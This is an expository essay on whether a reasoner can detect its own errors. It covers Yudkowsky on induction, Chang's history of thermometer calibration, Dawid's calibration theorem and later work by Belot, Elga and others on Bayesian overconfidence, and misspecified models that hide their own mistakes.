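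Yudkowsky's answer is to keep questioning every assumption, including this one, with the mind one already has. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well brains work and on which problems. He denies that this permits circular logic. Suppose a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, "Everything on this paper is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." Nothing connects the writing to actual helium, so the figure could be right only by a miraculous coincidence. Brains are different, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated minds that learned backwards. Yudkowsky grants that most randomly generated minds might settle into a coherent but incorrect view, but says that ours did not arise at random.

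A counter-inductive reasoner, which expects past patterns to reverse, could follow this advice faithfully and change nothing. It would agree that its rule has worked terribly and conclude that the rule is about to start working. It would also agree that natural selection has always eliminated minds like its own and conclude that this will probably stop. Yudkowsky insists that the point is to win, not to be consistent, but this reasoner expects its rule to win tomorrow. The essay therefore gives it no reason to change that it would accept. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, remarking that "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock". His advice is good for people whose standards are already decent. If natural selection kept our ancestors from learning backwards, it did so by killing those who tried, so the correction came from the world and not from reflection.

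But even a small doubt about the reversed rule could let a reasoner correct the error. The reversed rule gives ten sunrises in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11, or about one in 40 million. Laplace's rule gives them 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or one in eleven, which is about 3.6 million times as high. A reasoner who began by giving Laplace's rule a one-in-a-million chance of being right would therefore give it a probability of 0.78 after ten sunrises. A reasoner who began by giving it no chance would still give it a probability of zero, like the person in Poston's example who was certain that the coin was fair. Yudkowsky's description of people who leave a religion fits this pattern. They notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the creation story makes no sense even on its own terms, and so they judge the faith partly by standards that did not come from it.

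Ordinary induction also has an advantage over the reversed rule, because only its successes support it and its failures count against it. Yudkowsky says that if the future stopped resembling the past, he would have to question the principle that it will. The reversed rule gains support from its failures, and its user would lose confidence in it if it ever began to succeed. A person who reasons inductively can therefore notice some failures of their own method, although this does not prove that induction will work tomorrow.

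In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky adds that coherence after reflection is no special sign of trustworthiness, since four copies of an imaginary map will all match it. He thinks justifying a rule by using it to examine itself differs from circular logic, but admits he has not worked out exactly how.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

The history of the thermometer shows that self-correction can work even when nobody has the right answers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes the original difficulty in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would plot its volume against the real temperature, but that requires a thermometer one already trusts. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but testing the theory also requires a trusted thermometer.

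People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. They trusted the earliest instruments, tubes of liquid without a numbered scale, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the instruments more than their skin. Someone who soaks one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same bucket of lukewarm water, feels cold in one hand and warmth in the other. A tube of liquid gives one reading for the bucket. People could discover the flaw in their original standard because it gave two results where they expected one.

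A numbered scale needed fixed points, which also took work to establish. Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* how Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from water. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at a standard pressure was a more reliable reference than boiling water.

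Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points disagreed in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book, when mercury showed 50°C, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, which put boiling at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on mercury, 33.7 on alcohol and 19.2 on water. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder, and nobody had a thermometer that could settle the disagreement.

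In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tried something more modest. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He called this property comparability. Testing it requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. Mercury failed because different kinds of glass expand differently as they heat up:

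| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers were much more consistent. Regnault compared two containing air of different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. When he compared different gases, air agreed with hydrogen and carbon dioxide to within about 0.2 degrees, according to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter of an old handbook on measuring high temperatures. But sulphur dioxide read 317.73 when air read 320.68. Regnault chose air as his standard above 100°C.

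Regnault's apparatus contained mercury thermometers, the kind of instrument he was about to replace. He relied on them very little, using them to allow for the air in the apparatus's thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, so the faults of mercury mattered little there. In any case, Regnault judged the instruments by whether their final readings agreed.

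### What Regnault's test could not expose

Thermometers that agree with one another can still share an error. If every glassmaker had used the same recipe, Regnault might have found that mercury thermometers agreed closely, and kept using them. He sensibly varied the density of the air in his air thermometers, but he could not vary whatever all gases have in common, so comparing those thermometers could not reveal an error from that source.

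Suppose the true temperature is T and every gas expands in proportion to some nonlinear function g(T), with g(0) = 0 and g(100) = 100. Every gas thermometer then reads g(T), so they all agree at every temperature, even where g(T) differs from T. Regnault's results could not rule this out. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised the close agreement between air thermometers but called their scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

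Thomson proposed a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. A given amount of heat passing through an ideal engine from one degree to the next would do the same amount of work anywhere on it. According to the NYU slides, when the air thermometer read 200, Thomson's scale read 180.4. Agreement between air thermometers could not show which number was better.

Thomson's starting point was faulty too. He had assumed that an engine does work by letting heat pass from hot to cold, without using any of it up. In 1848 he thought that turning heat into work was "probably impossible", though he noted that James Joule disagreed. Joule's experiments eventually changed his mind, and in 1854 he adopted a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. On this scale the air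 thermometer was nearly right after all, reading about 0.4 degrees too low at 300 degrees.

Joule and Thomson had worked this out by forcing gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but real gases cool slightly, and the amount of cooling shows how far their expansion departs from the ideal. Thermometry thus drew on experiments on work and flowing gas, not only on comparisons between thermometers. Better comparisons also helped. By 1888 Pierre Chappuis had found systematic differences of a few hundredths of a degree between hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers, which Regnault's methods were too coarse to detect.

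### Why going round the circle can help

Chang calls this gradual improvement "epistemic iteration". Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before it and may lead people to correct that earlier stage. His simplest example, in the NYU slides, is an error in experiments that mix two fluids in a vessel, where the vessel's own temperature affects the result. The remedy is to mix the fluids, read the temperature, bring the vessel to that temperature and start again with fresh fluids.

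Suppose that the mixture alone would settle at 60°C, that the vessel holds a tenth as much heat per degree as the fluids, and that it starts at 50°C. The first reading is (60 + 0.1 × 50)/1.1 = 59.09. If the vessel starts each later round at the previous reading, the second reading is 59.92 and the third is 59.99. Each round removes ten elevenths of the remaining error, although nobody knew beforehand that the answer was 60. If the thermometer's scale is uneven, the procedure still removes the vessel's effect, because the vessel and the mixture still end up at the same temperature, and the only error left in the final reading comes from the scale.

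Later physicists used a similar procedure on the air thermometer itself. The formula for its correction contains the true temperature, which they didn't have, so they used the air thermometer's reading instead. This apparent circularity does little harm, because an error of 0.4 degrees at 300°C changes the calculated correction by only about a thousandth of a degree. The physicists could then recalibrate the thermometer and repeat the calculation.

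Iteration works here because the starting point is close enough to the answer for each round to shrink the error. Chang compares it with Newton's method for solving equations, which has the same requirement. For example, the solution to arctan(x) = 0 is 0. If we start at 1, the method's next guesses are −0.57, 0.12 and −0.001. If we start at 2, they are −3.5, 14 and −279, and later guesses move even farther from 0. The counter-inductive reasoner is like the second case, since each day's evidence makes its forecast worse.

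Someone using Newton's method can see when the numbers diverge, but there is no such warning when a process converges on a wrong answer. Regnault's test might have left two types of thermometer, with perfect agreement within each type but not between them, and comparability would have given no basis for choosing one. Chang accepts this sort of limit. He says that even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, nobody can use it as a working criterion, and he judges progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Some scientific realists reply that stability without truth is not enough.

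Chang also recalls speaking to psychiatrists who worried that their constantly revised diagnostic categories might get stuck in a "local minimum", a stable arrangement that is not the best one. He told them not to look down on local minima, because stability has some value. That is reasonable advice for people who need a shared vocabulary to treat patients. But a diagnostic manual might stop changing either because its categories fit the patients or because clinicians who trained with it have all learned to see patients the same way.

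## Can a consistent reasoner discover that it is badly calibrated?

The user of the reversed rule is wrong every morning and still expects to be right the next day. All Bayesians, who hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, have a less absurd version of this confidence. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a probabilistically coherent forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run.

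Suppose that every evening a forecaster states the probability of rain the next day. They start with a prior over every possible course of the weather, and each forecast is the probability that the prior implies given everything they have seen so far. Someone else picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available the evening before. The rule might pick every day, only days with a forecast near 30%, or only Tuesdays that follow a storm. As long as the rule never stops picking days, the forecaster is certain that the difference between the proportion of rainy days among those picked and the average forecast for them will shrink to zero.

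The idea of the proof is simple. Let f be the forecast for a day and y the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The forecaster expects the error, y − f, to be zero on average, because f is their own expectation of y. This is so whatever happened on earlier days, so in the forecaster's view the errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4. The average error over n days therefore has a variance of at most

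n × (1/4) / n² = 1/(4n)

After 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most half a percentage point. Dawid's full proof treats the errors as winnings in a fair game (a martingale) and shows that the average error goes to zero with probability 1. Picking only some of the days makes no difference, because a gambler who chooses which rounds of a fair game to play is still playing a fair game.

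All the probabilities in this proof are the forecaster's own. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, so the theorem applies to them. They are certain that they will be perfectly calibrated, but at least one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

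### Eighty days out of a hundred

Dawid also considers a forecaster who states a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. The forecaster thinks the maximum is as likely to be above the median as below it. Suppose that 80% of the maximums turn out higher than the medians. Anyone else would conclude that the medians are too low, but a coherent forecaster can't draw that conclusion.

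They set each median using everything they knew at the time, including the record of earlier misses. By definition, they gave the next day a 1/2 probability of exceeding it, whatever that record was. So in their view the results are like tosses of a coin they are certain is fair, and eighty hot days do not change the chance that tomorrow will exceed tomorrow's median.

With a sensible prior, the forecaster will raise their medians after a warm spell. But tomorrow's median already includes every correction that the prior allows, so if most days are still hotter than the medians after many months, those corrections have been too small.

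The usual advice to a badly calibrated forecaster is to recalibrate. If it rains on only 20% of the days on which they say 30%, they should say 20% instead. This is often good advice for someone using another person's forecasts, but a forecaster who applies it to their own gives two different probabilities to the same event. Changing a probability can be consistent if the person has seen new evidence, but here the forecaster had already seen the record when they said 30%.

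Dawid found this conclusion hard to accept because bad calibration is common in practice and he was attracted to the principle, which Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to a real possibility. Coherence forces the forecaster to break this rule. Dawid advised treating one's own prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and change or replace when it clearly doesn't. He admitted that this is incoherent.

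Kadane was less troubled, pointing out that a complete prior would have to specify how the forecaster will respond to every possible future observation, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet. No person could write one down. If someone did, the prior would already include their response to eighty hot days, and he saw no obvious reason for them to respond differently when the days came. This reply is reasonable for people, whose stated probabilities only approximate a prior that they have never worked out. Someone who recalibrates may just be improving the approximation. The reply doesn't help a reasoner that really does have a complete prior and follows it exactly.

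### When the answers stay hidden

Dawid's theorem requires the forecaster to see the outcomes. Kadane and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein examined the case without this feedback in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982). They considered events that look alike to the forecaster, so that their order doesn't matter. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated on such events only if they also regard the events as independent.

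A coherent reasoner can be practically certain that they are badly calibrated. Suppose someone answers 1,000 quiz questions, gives each answer a 70% chance of being right, and sees no results until the end. They think it equally likely that they know the subject well, in which case 90% of their answers are right, and that they know it badly, in which case 50% are. Their 70% is coherent with these beliefs, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, but the proportion of right answers will be close to either 90% or 50%. If they learned each result before the next question, their probabilities would soon move towards whichever figure is correct, and they could expect to be well calibrated from then on.

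Such a person can doubt their calibration because they don't treat the answers as independent. Learning that one answer was right would raise their probability that the next is right from 0.70 to about 0.76. Dawid cites an argument by J. M. Harrison that anybody who is unsure of their calibration must connect even the height of the Eiffel Tower with the freezing point of mercury, because the same person is estimating both.

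So coherence doesn't always require confidence in one's own calibration. But the quiz-taker's doubt doesn't help them improve. They may be right more often than they say or less often, and the two possibilities average out at exactly 70%, so that remains their best forecast. People who debate what is ultimately valuable are mostly in this position, since nobody tells them the right answers. They can coherently suspect that they are badly wrong and have no idea in which direction to change their views.

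### Weather that no prior can handle

At the end of his paper, Dawid asked whether a prior could take enough account of its own record to keep its user well calibrated whatever happened, and he doubted it. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), David Oakes proved that no prior can do this.

For any forecaster, we can imagine weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast x is 1/2 or less, the chance of rain is x + 1/2. When x is more than 1/2, the chance is 1 − x. A forecast of 30% then goes with an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% with a 20% chance. The forecast never equals the chance, so if the forecaster gives some forecast again and again, the proportion of rainy days after it will approach a different number. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster assigns probability zero to such a record.

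Even a simple weather pattern can make a consistent forecaster badly calibrated. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days in n, and that it rains whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. The forecasts are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the weather alternates between dry and wet. It never rains when the forecast is 1/2 and always rains when it is lower. A check on all the days together would miss this, because it rains on half of them and the forecasts approach 1/2.

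### Why everyone expects the best score

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Somebody who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Statisticians therefore also use scoring rules, which assign a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

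Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4. Under a squared-error penalty, the first person expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for their own forecast and 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30 for their rival's. The rival, using 0.4, expects 0.24 for their own forecast and 0.33 for the first person's.

| How often the event happens | Average penalty for saying 0.7 | Average penalty for saying 0.4 |
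|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time, as the first person expects | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 40% of the time, as the rival expects | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Each of them expects to win. If such events really happen 40% of the time, the first person is mistaken, but their own calculation can't reveal it. More generally, someone whose probability is p expects a forecast of q to cost

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

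The last term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so each person expects their own probability to score better than any other number. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Some rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so they would have a reason to exaggerate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers who argue about belief in terms of accuracy now most commonly assume strictly proper rules.

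The reversed rule passes this test easily. After a hundred sunrises, its user assigns a probability of 1/102 to another sunrise. They expect a Brier penalty of about 0.01 for themselves and 0.97 for a user of Laplace's rule. When the Sun rises, they receive a penalty of 0.98, and the user of Laplace's rule receives 0.0001.

The philosopher David Lewis described the general problem a decade before Dawid. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he compared choosing a method of learning from evidence to choosing among consumer magazines that all publish rankings of consumer magazines. Nobody could use the rankings to choose a magazine without first deciding whose rankings to trust. He called a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as its rivals. Lewis thought this was necessary for stable trust, since anyone who trusts a method that recommends another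 should switch. He did not think it was sufficient, because someone who consults a crystal ball may also conclude that crystal-gazing is the best method.

How much the test excludes depends on how one measures accuracy. Lewis applied it to Rudolf Carnap's family of rules, which includes Laplace's, and used Carnap's measure of accuracy, which is based on squared errors in estimating frequencies from samples. For any given sample, only one rule in the family was immodest. If the sample was a single red ball, that rule required certainty that the next ball would be red, which Lewis considered so unreasonable that he preferred to change the measure. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the test excludes too little, because every coherent reasoner passes.

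None of this stops people from deferring to someone better informed. The person who says 0.7 expects to beat any other number a rival might write down now. But they can still expect a meteorologist with a radar screen to score better than they will, because the meteorologist's number will depend on facts the person hasn't seen.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Bayesians have long been reassured by theorems about convergence to the truth. Roughly, if an endless series of observations would settle a question, a Bayesian is certain that their probability for the right answer will approach 1 as the observations come in. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that this certainty is a defect because Bayesians must have it even for tasks where failure is the typical outcome.

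Suppose a forecaster records whether a volcano erupts each year and estimates the probability that it will eventually fall silent for ever. No finite record can settle this. Suppose also that enough quiet years would always raise the forecaster's probability above 50%, and later eruptions could always bring it back below. If the volcano stays quiet just long enough to raise the probability above 50%, then erupts enough to bring it back below, and repeats this pattern for ever, the forecaster will change their mind endlessly. Yet the forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of all such histories.

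Belot uses "typical" in a technical sense that can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding any finite number of years to the volcano's history. A set of histories is typical if the second player can ensure that the finished history belongs to it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player can use each turn to add enough quiet years to convince the forecaster, then enough eruptions to change their mind again. The histories that defeat this forecaster are therefore typical.

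Belot grants that any open-minded method of answering such questions has the same trouble, Bayesian or not, but he objects that Bayesians must be certain of avoiding it. Someone choosing a prior can reasonably think there is some chance of meeting a history on which it would fail, but once they adopt the prior they must give that chance zero. They can alter the prior to handle some of those histories, but the new prior will fail on others. Likewise, every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated both on days when they say at least 50% and on days when they say less, but each fails on typical sequences, as the user of Laplace's rule did with alternating weather.

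The certainty applies only to questions that the evidence would settle. Suppose someone sees only the results of tossing a coin, and wants to know both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A sensible Bayesian expects to learn the bias but admits that they may never learn the denomination. A coherent reasoner can therefore recognise that its evidence can't answer some questions, but it can't give any probability to being misled for ever on the others.

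How worrying the charge is depends partly on whether typical histories deserve to be taken seriously, and many don't. In the same game played with coin tosses, the second player can always add enough heads to push their proportion above 90%. Sequences in which the proportion of heads settles at one half are therefore not typical, even though they are what anyone should expect from a fair coin. The philosopher Simon Huttegger objects that topology, the branch of mathematics this notion of typicality comes from, was never a theory of what to believe. That seems right. But part of Belot's complaint doesn't depend on typicality, since some histories would make the forecaster fail, and the forecaster must give zero probability to encountering one of them.

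### Modest forecasters who are fooled anyway

The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that if infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga replied to Belot that Bayesians can drop this rule. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already given a reason to drop it, using the example of a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need the same probability, and under countable additivity these probabilities would have to add up to 1. But their sum exceeds 1 if each is positive and is 0 if each is zero, so no one who accepts the rule can regard the lottery as fair. A Bayesian who requires probabilities to add up only for finite lists can give every ticket a probability of zero. Elga showed that such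 a Bayesian can also give a positive probability to never reaching the truth.

Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart argued in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that Belot asks only that modesty about typical failures be permitted. Several of his critics had taken him to require it, and had objected to that requirement, which would forbid even the ordinary probabilities for a fair coin. Nielsen and Stewart then proved that finite additivity does permit modesty. For any ordinary prior, there is a finitely additive one that gives the same probability to every finite record of observations and also gives a positive probability to every typical set of histories on which its user would fail.

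Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, objected that this is modesty in name only. They call a person's credences deceptive when the evidence leads the person to become certain of a falsehood. To that person, this feels exactly like becoming certain of a truth. In Elga's example, a person considers whether the proportion of heads will settle at exactly 90%, and gives probability 1 to ending up certain of the wrong answer. But once the evidence has made them certain, they act on that certainty as if they had never doubted it. Gong and colleagues also object that, in one version of Nielsen and Stewart's construction, a person starts out certain that the proportion of heads will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, since such sequences are typical, and no observation can shift that belief.

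Ordinary priors can mislead people too. Someone who uses Laplace's rule is certain that the proportion of rainy days will settle. If it kept swinging instead, they would stay certain that it was about to settle. The modest Bayesian differs only in having given such an outcome a positive probability beforehand. Gong and colleagues seem right that this admission is worth little if it never changes a later belief or decision.

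In *Pride and Probability*, Francesca Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks how often Belot's problem arises. She finds that it depends on the complexity of the question the Bayesian is trying to answer. If a fixed number of observations will settle the question, such as whether the first hundred patients all recovered, a Bayesian who gives every finite record positive probability reaches the truth on every possible sequence. If observations can prove a "yes" but not a "no", the same Bayesian reaches the truth on typical sequences. For example, someone who believes that a coin is fair is certain that heads will eventually come up, and is wrong only if the coin lands tails forever.

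The guarantee fails one level of complexity higher, where the question about the volcano belongs. Zaffora Blando shows that for any such prior that a computer could calculate, there are questions at this level and at every level above it on which the Bayesian reaches the truth only on a negligible set of sequences. One of them is whether the data will look random by the standards of the Bayesian's own prior, that is, pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. The Bayesian is certain that the data will pass, and no finite record can change their mind. They are therefore always wrong about this question on sequences that fail at least one test, and such sequences are typical in Belot's sense.

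### What a coherent forecaster can still notice

Coherent forecasters who see how their forecasts turn out all expect to be well calibrated, whether their priors are good or terrible, so asking them is a useless check. Asking them whose probabilities will score best is equally useless, because each will name their own. A prior provides no evidence of its own quality unless someone has compared it with something else.

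A coherent forecaster can still be surprised. The forecaster in Denver can work out that the chance of the temperature exceeding the median on 80 or more days in 100 was about one in 1.8 billion, and can see from the thermometer that it happened. The theorem describes what the forecaster expected, which can differ from what happens. The quiz-taker who never sees the answers cannot be surprised this way, however badly calibrated they are.

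Improbability alone is weak evidence against the prior, though, because any exact sequence of a hundred days above and below the median has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, even one with fifty of each. Dawid therefore says that a result casts doubt on the prior if the forecaster chose the test in advance. For example, they might decide on 1 January to reconsider everything if 80 of the next 100 days exceed the medians. If that happens, they can't use Bayes' theorem to decide what to do, because it only moves probability among possibilities that the prior already includes. Statisticians have ways to test a whole model against its record, but using them requires temporarily reasoning outside the prior.

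The forecaster can avoid some of this trouble by starting with a small doubt, like the one that could help a user of the reversed rule. Suppose they had given a one-in-a-million chance that their usual way of judging temperatures is biased, so that 80% of days exceed the figure it produces. Eighty such days in a hundred are about 230 million times as probable if the method is biased in this way as if its figures are true medians. The forecaster would now be more than 99% sure of the bias, and would have begun to raise their medians well before the hundredth day, while remaining coherent.

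This works only for mistakes that the forecaster thought of including. Dawid's theorem also applies to the enlarged prior, so the forecaster is again certain of being calibrated in the long run, and Oakes's proof shows that some sequences of weather would still make them wrong. Replacing the prior after a surprise breaks the rules of coherence, and Dawid concedes that nobody can guarantee it will leave a forecaster better calibrated than one who keeps them.

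## When does evidence expose a wrong model, and when does it not?

A small doubt can help a forecaster correct a mistake only if it gives some probability to the truth. Often nobody has thought of the true hypothesis, so it is missing from the list of possibilities. Statisticians call such a list a misspecified model. Updating by Bayes' theorem still moves probability towards the hypotheses on the list that fit the data best, and it can make a person almost certain of one that is false.

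Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time. They begin undecided. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 40% are

(0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰ / (0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads they are about 10²⁹ to 1.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models that no finite list of numbers can describe. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome y really has probability p(y), and a hypothesis gives it q(y), the divergence is

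D = sum over all outcomes of p(y) × ln[p(y) / q(y)]

For the fair coin, D is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one. Each toss adds the difference, about 0.067 on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis. Even a slightly closer hypothesis therefore ends up with nearly all the probability.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in this sense may look far from it in others. Suppose a machine fails on 1% of days, and an engineer considers only two hypotheses, that it never fails and that it fails on 30% of days. Zero is much closer to 1% than 30% is, but the first failure rules out zero, and the engineer becomes certain of 30%.

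Belief may also never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, as Berk pointed out. If the coin-tosser's two hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads, the odds in favour of 60% are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, a gap of 100 is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Later the gap will reverse, and the person will become just as certain of the opposite. Anyone who sees this happen a few times has good reason to doubt their list of hypotheses.

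With hypotheses of 40% and 70%, there are no reversals, and confidence in 40% grows. The tosses still give clear evidence that 40% is wrong, since a 40% coin would give about 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, and this one gave 500. But Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, and 70% fits the tosses even worse.

In other cases the record contains no such evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper counts only passers-by and sales. Perhaps 20% of passers-by come in and half of those buy something, or perhaps half come in and 20% of those buy. Both hypotheses imply that 10% of passers-by buy, so more of the same counts would never change the odds between them. Unlike the coin-tosser, who already has the data they need, the shopkeeper needs a different kind of data, which they could collect in an afternoon by counting the people who come in.

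### The weather after rain

People can also have the right data and never look at it in the right way. To put numbers on an example from Dawid, suppose that half of all days are wet and each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A forecaster who believes that the days are independent says every evening that the next day has a 50% chance of being wet.

| Days checked | Average forecast of rain | Share of days with rain |
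|---|---|---|
| All days | 50% | 50% |
| Days after a wet day | 50% | 80% |
| Days after a dry day | 50% | 20% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, so recalibrating, the usual advice, would change nothing. Yet a neighbour who says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day would have an average Brier penalty of 0.16, compared with the forecaster's 0.25. Dawid's own forecaster starts with Laplace's rule and learns the 50% from experience, but this makes little difference because the rule uses only the number of wet days and ignores their order. He calls ordinary calibration a poor test of this kind of model, since the model would pass in almost any weather with a steady long-run frequency of rain.

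Checking the days after rain would reveal the mistake within weeks, but the forecaster's model gives no reason to check them. It treats days as independent, so yesterday's rain is irrelevant to today's forecast. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster is also certain that, in the long run, it will rain on 50% of the days after rain. They expect the same result for Tuesdays or for days after a full moon. Someone who had noticed that wet weather tends to last would know to check the days after rain first, but the forecaster's model leaves out this pattern.

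### Errors that steer attention away from themselves

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, built a theory of when people wake up to mistakes like this. The people in it reason flawlessly from a misspecified prior. They can consult past data at almost no cost, but they attend only to data that their model says will help them decide what to do. Whether they discover a mistake depends on the ratio

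P(what they notice | their model) / P(what they notice | the true model)

If this ratio can fall towards zero over time, the mistake is unstable, and whoever is making it may eventually discover it. Otherwise the mistake is stable. The weather forecaster's mistake is stable because someone who is sure that every day has a 50% chance of rain doesn't need to keep records.

The paper's main example of a stable error is a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. Half of the patient's colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but the patient is sure that only 20% do without it. They track only the colds they treat, because they see no point in tracking the others. They correctly learn that 50% of treated colds clear up quickly, and conclude that the medicine adds 30 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth £20 to them, they value each dose at £6. If the medicine costs £4, they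 will keep buying it for life.

Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will find out by accident that it doesn't work. They expect their hair to grow back and to start buying shampoo soon, but they notice that they are still buying the elixir. Someone who believes in a useless cold remedy gets no such surprise, because colds always end anyway.

The economist Steven Levitt studied a bagel seller who had trained as an economist at MIT. The seller baked sensible quantities but for years charged the wrong prices, a mistake Levitt found in the seller's own data. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues explain that profits soon reveal a mistake about how many bagels people buy at the current price, but may not reveal one about how many they would buy at another price, because profits at the current price still match what the seller expects.

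In this theory, confident mistakes tend to last longer than hesitant ones, even when they are bigger. If the patient were unsure whether 1/8 or 1/4 of untreated colds clear up quickly, they might have a reason to keep count, and would find that neither was right. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and others that fits this prediction. Participants made repeated predictions, and many neglected base rates, which means they ignored how common something was to begin with. Those who received some of the relevant figures at the start were less likely to correct themselves than those who had to learn them from experience.

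Failing to draw a distinction that matters also tends to be a longer-lasting mistake than drawing one that doesn't. A forecaster who thought that Tuesdays had their own weather would keep separate records for Tuesdays and could discover from them that Tuesdays were like any other day. A forecaster who lumps together days that really do differ has no separate records to compare. This is worrying for any process of reflection, because people can discover that a distinction is pointless by using it, but they can't discover in the same way that they have missed one.

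In some ways the theory makes a wrong model too easy to detect. It usually compares people's model with the true one, as if somebody had already suggested the truth, but real people may be puzzled by their data for years before anyone does. It also underestimates what people notice, because it assumes they can ignore everything their model treats as irrelevant. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would still notice a mushroom cloud. But people can miss things much more conspicuous than a change in how often rain follows rain. In one study they cite, many experienced radiologists looking for cancer in lung scans failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it.

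### Actions that produce agreeable evidence

People's actions often affect what they observe, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study people who act on a wrong model, learn from the results, and adjust their actions. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a person's actions are the best ones given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data their actions produce as closely as their model allows.

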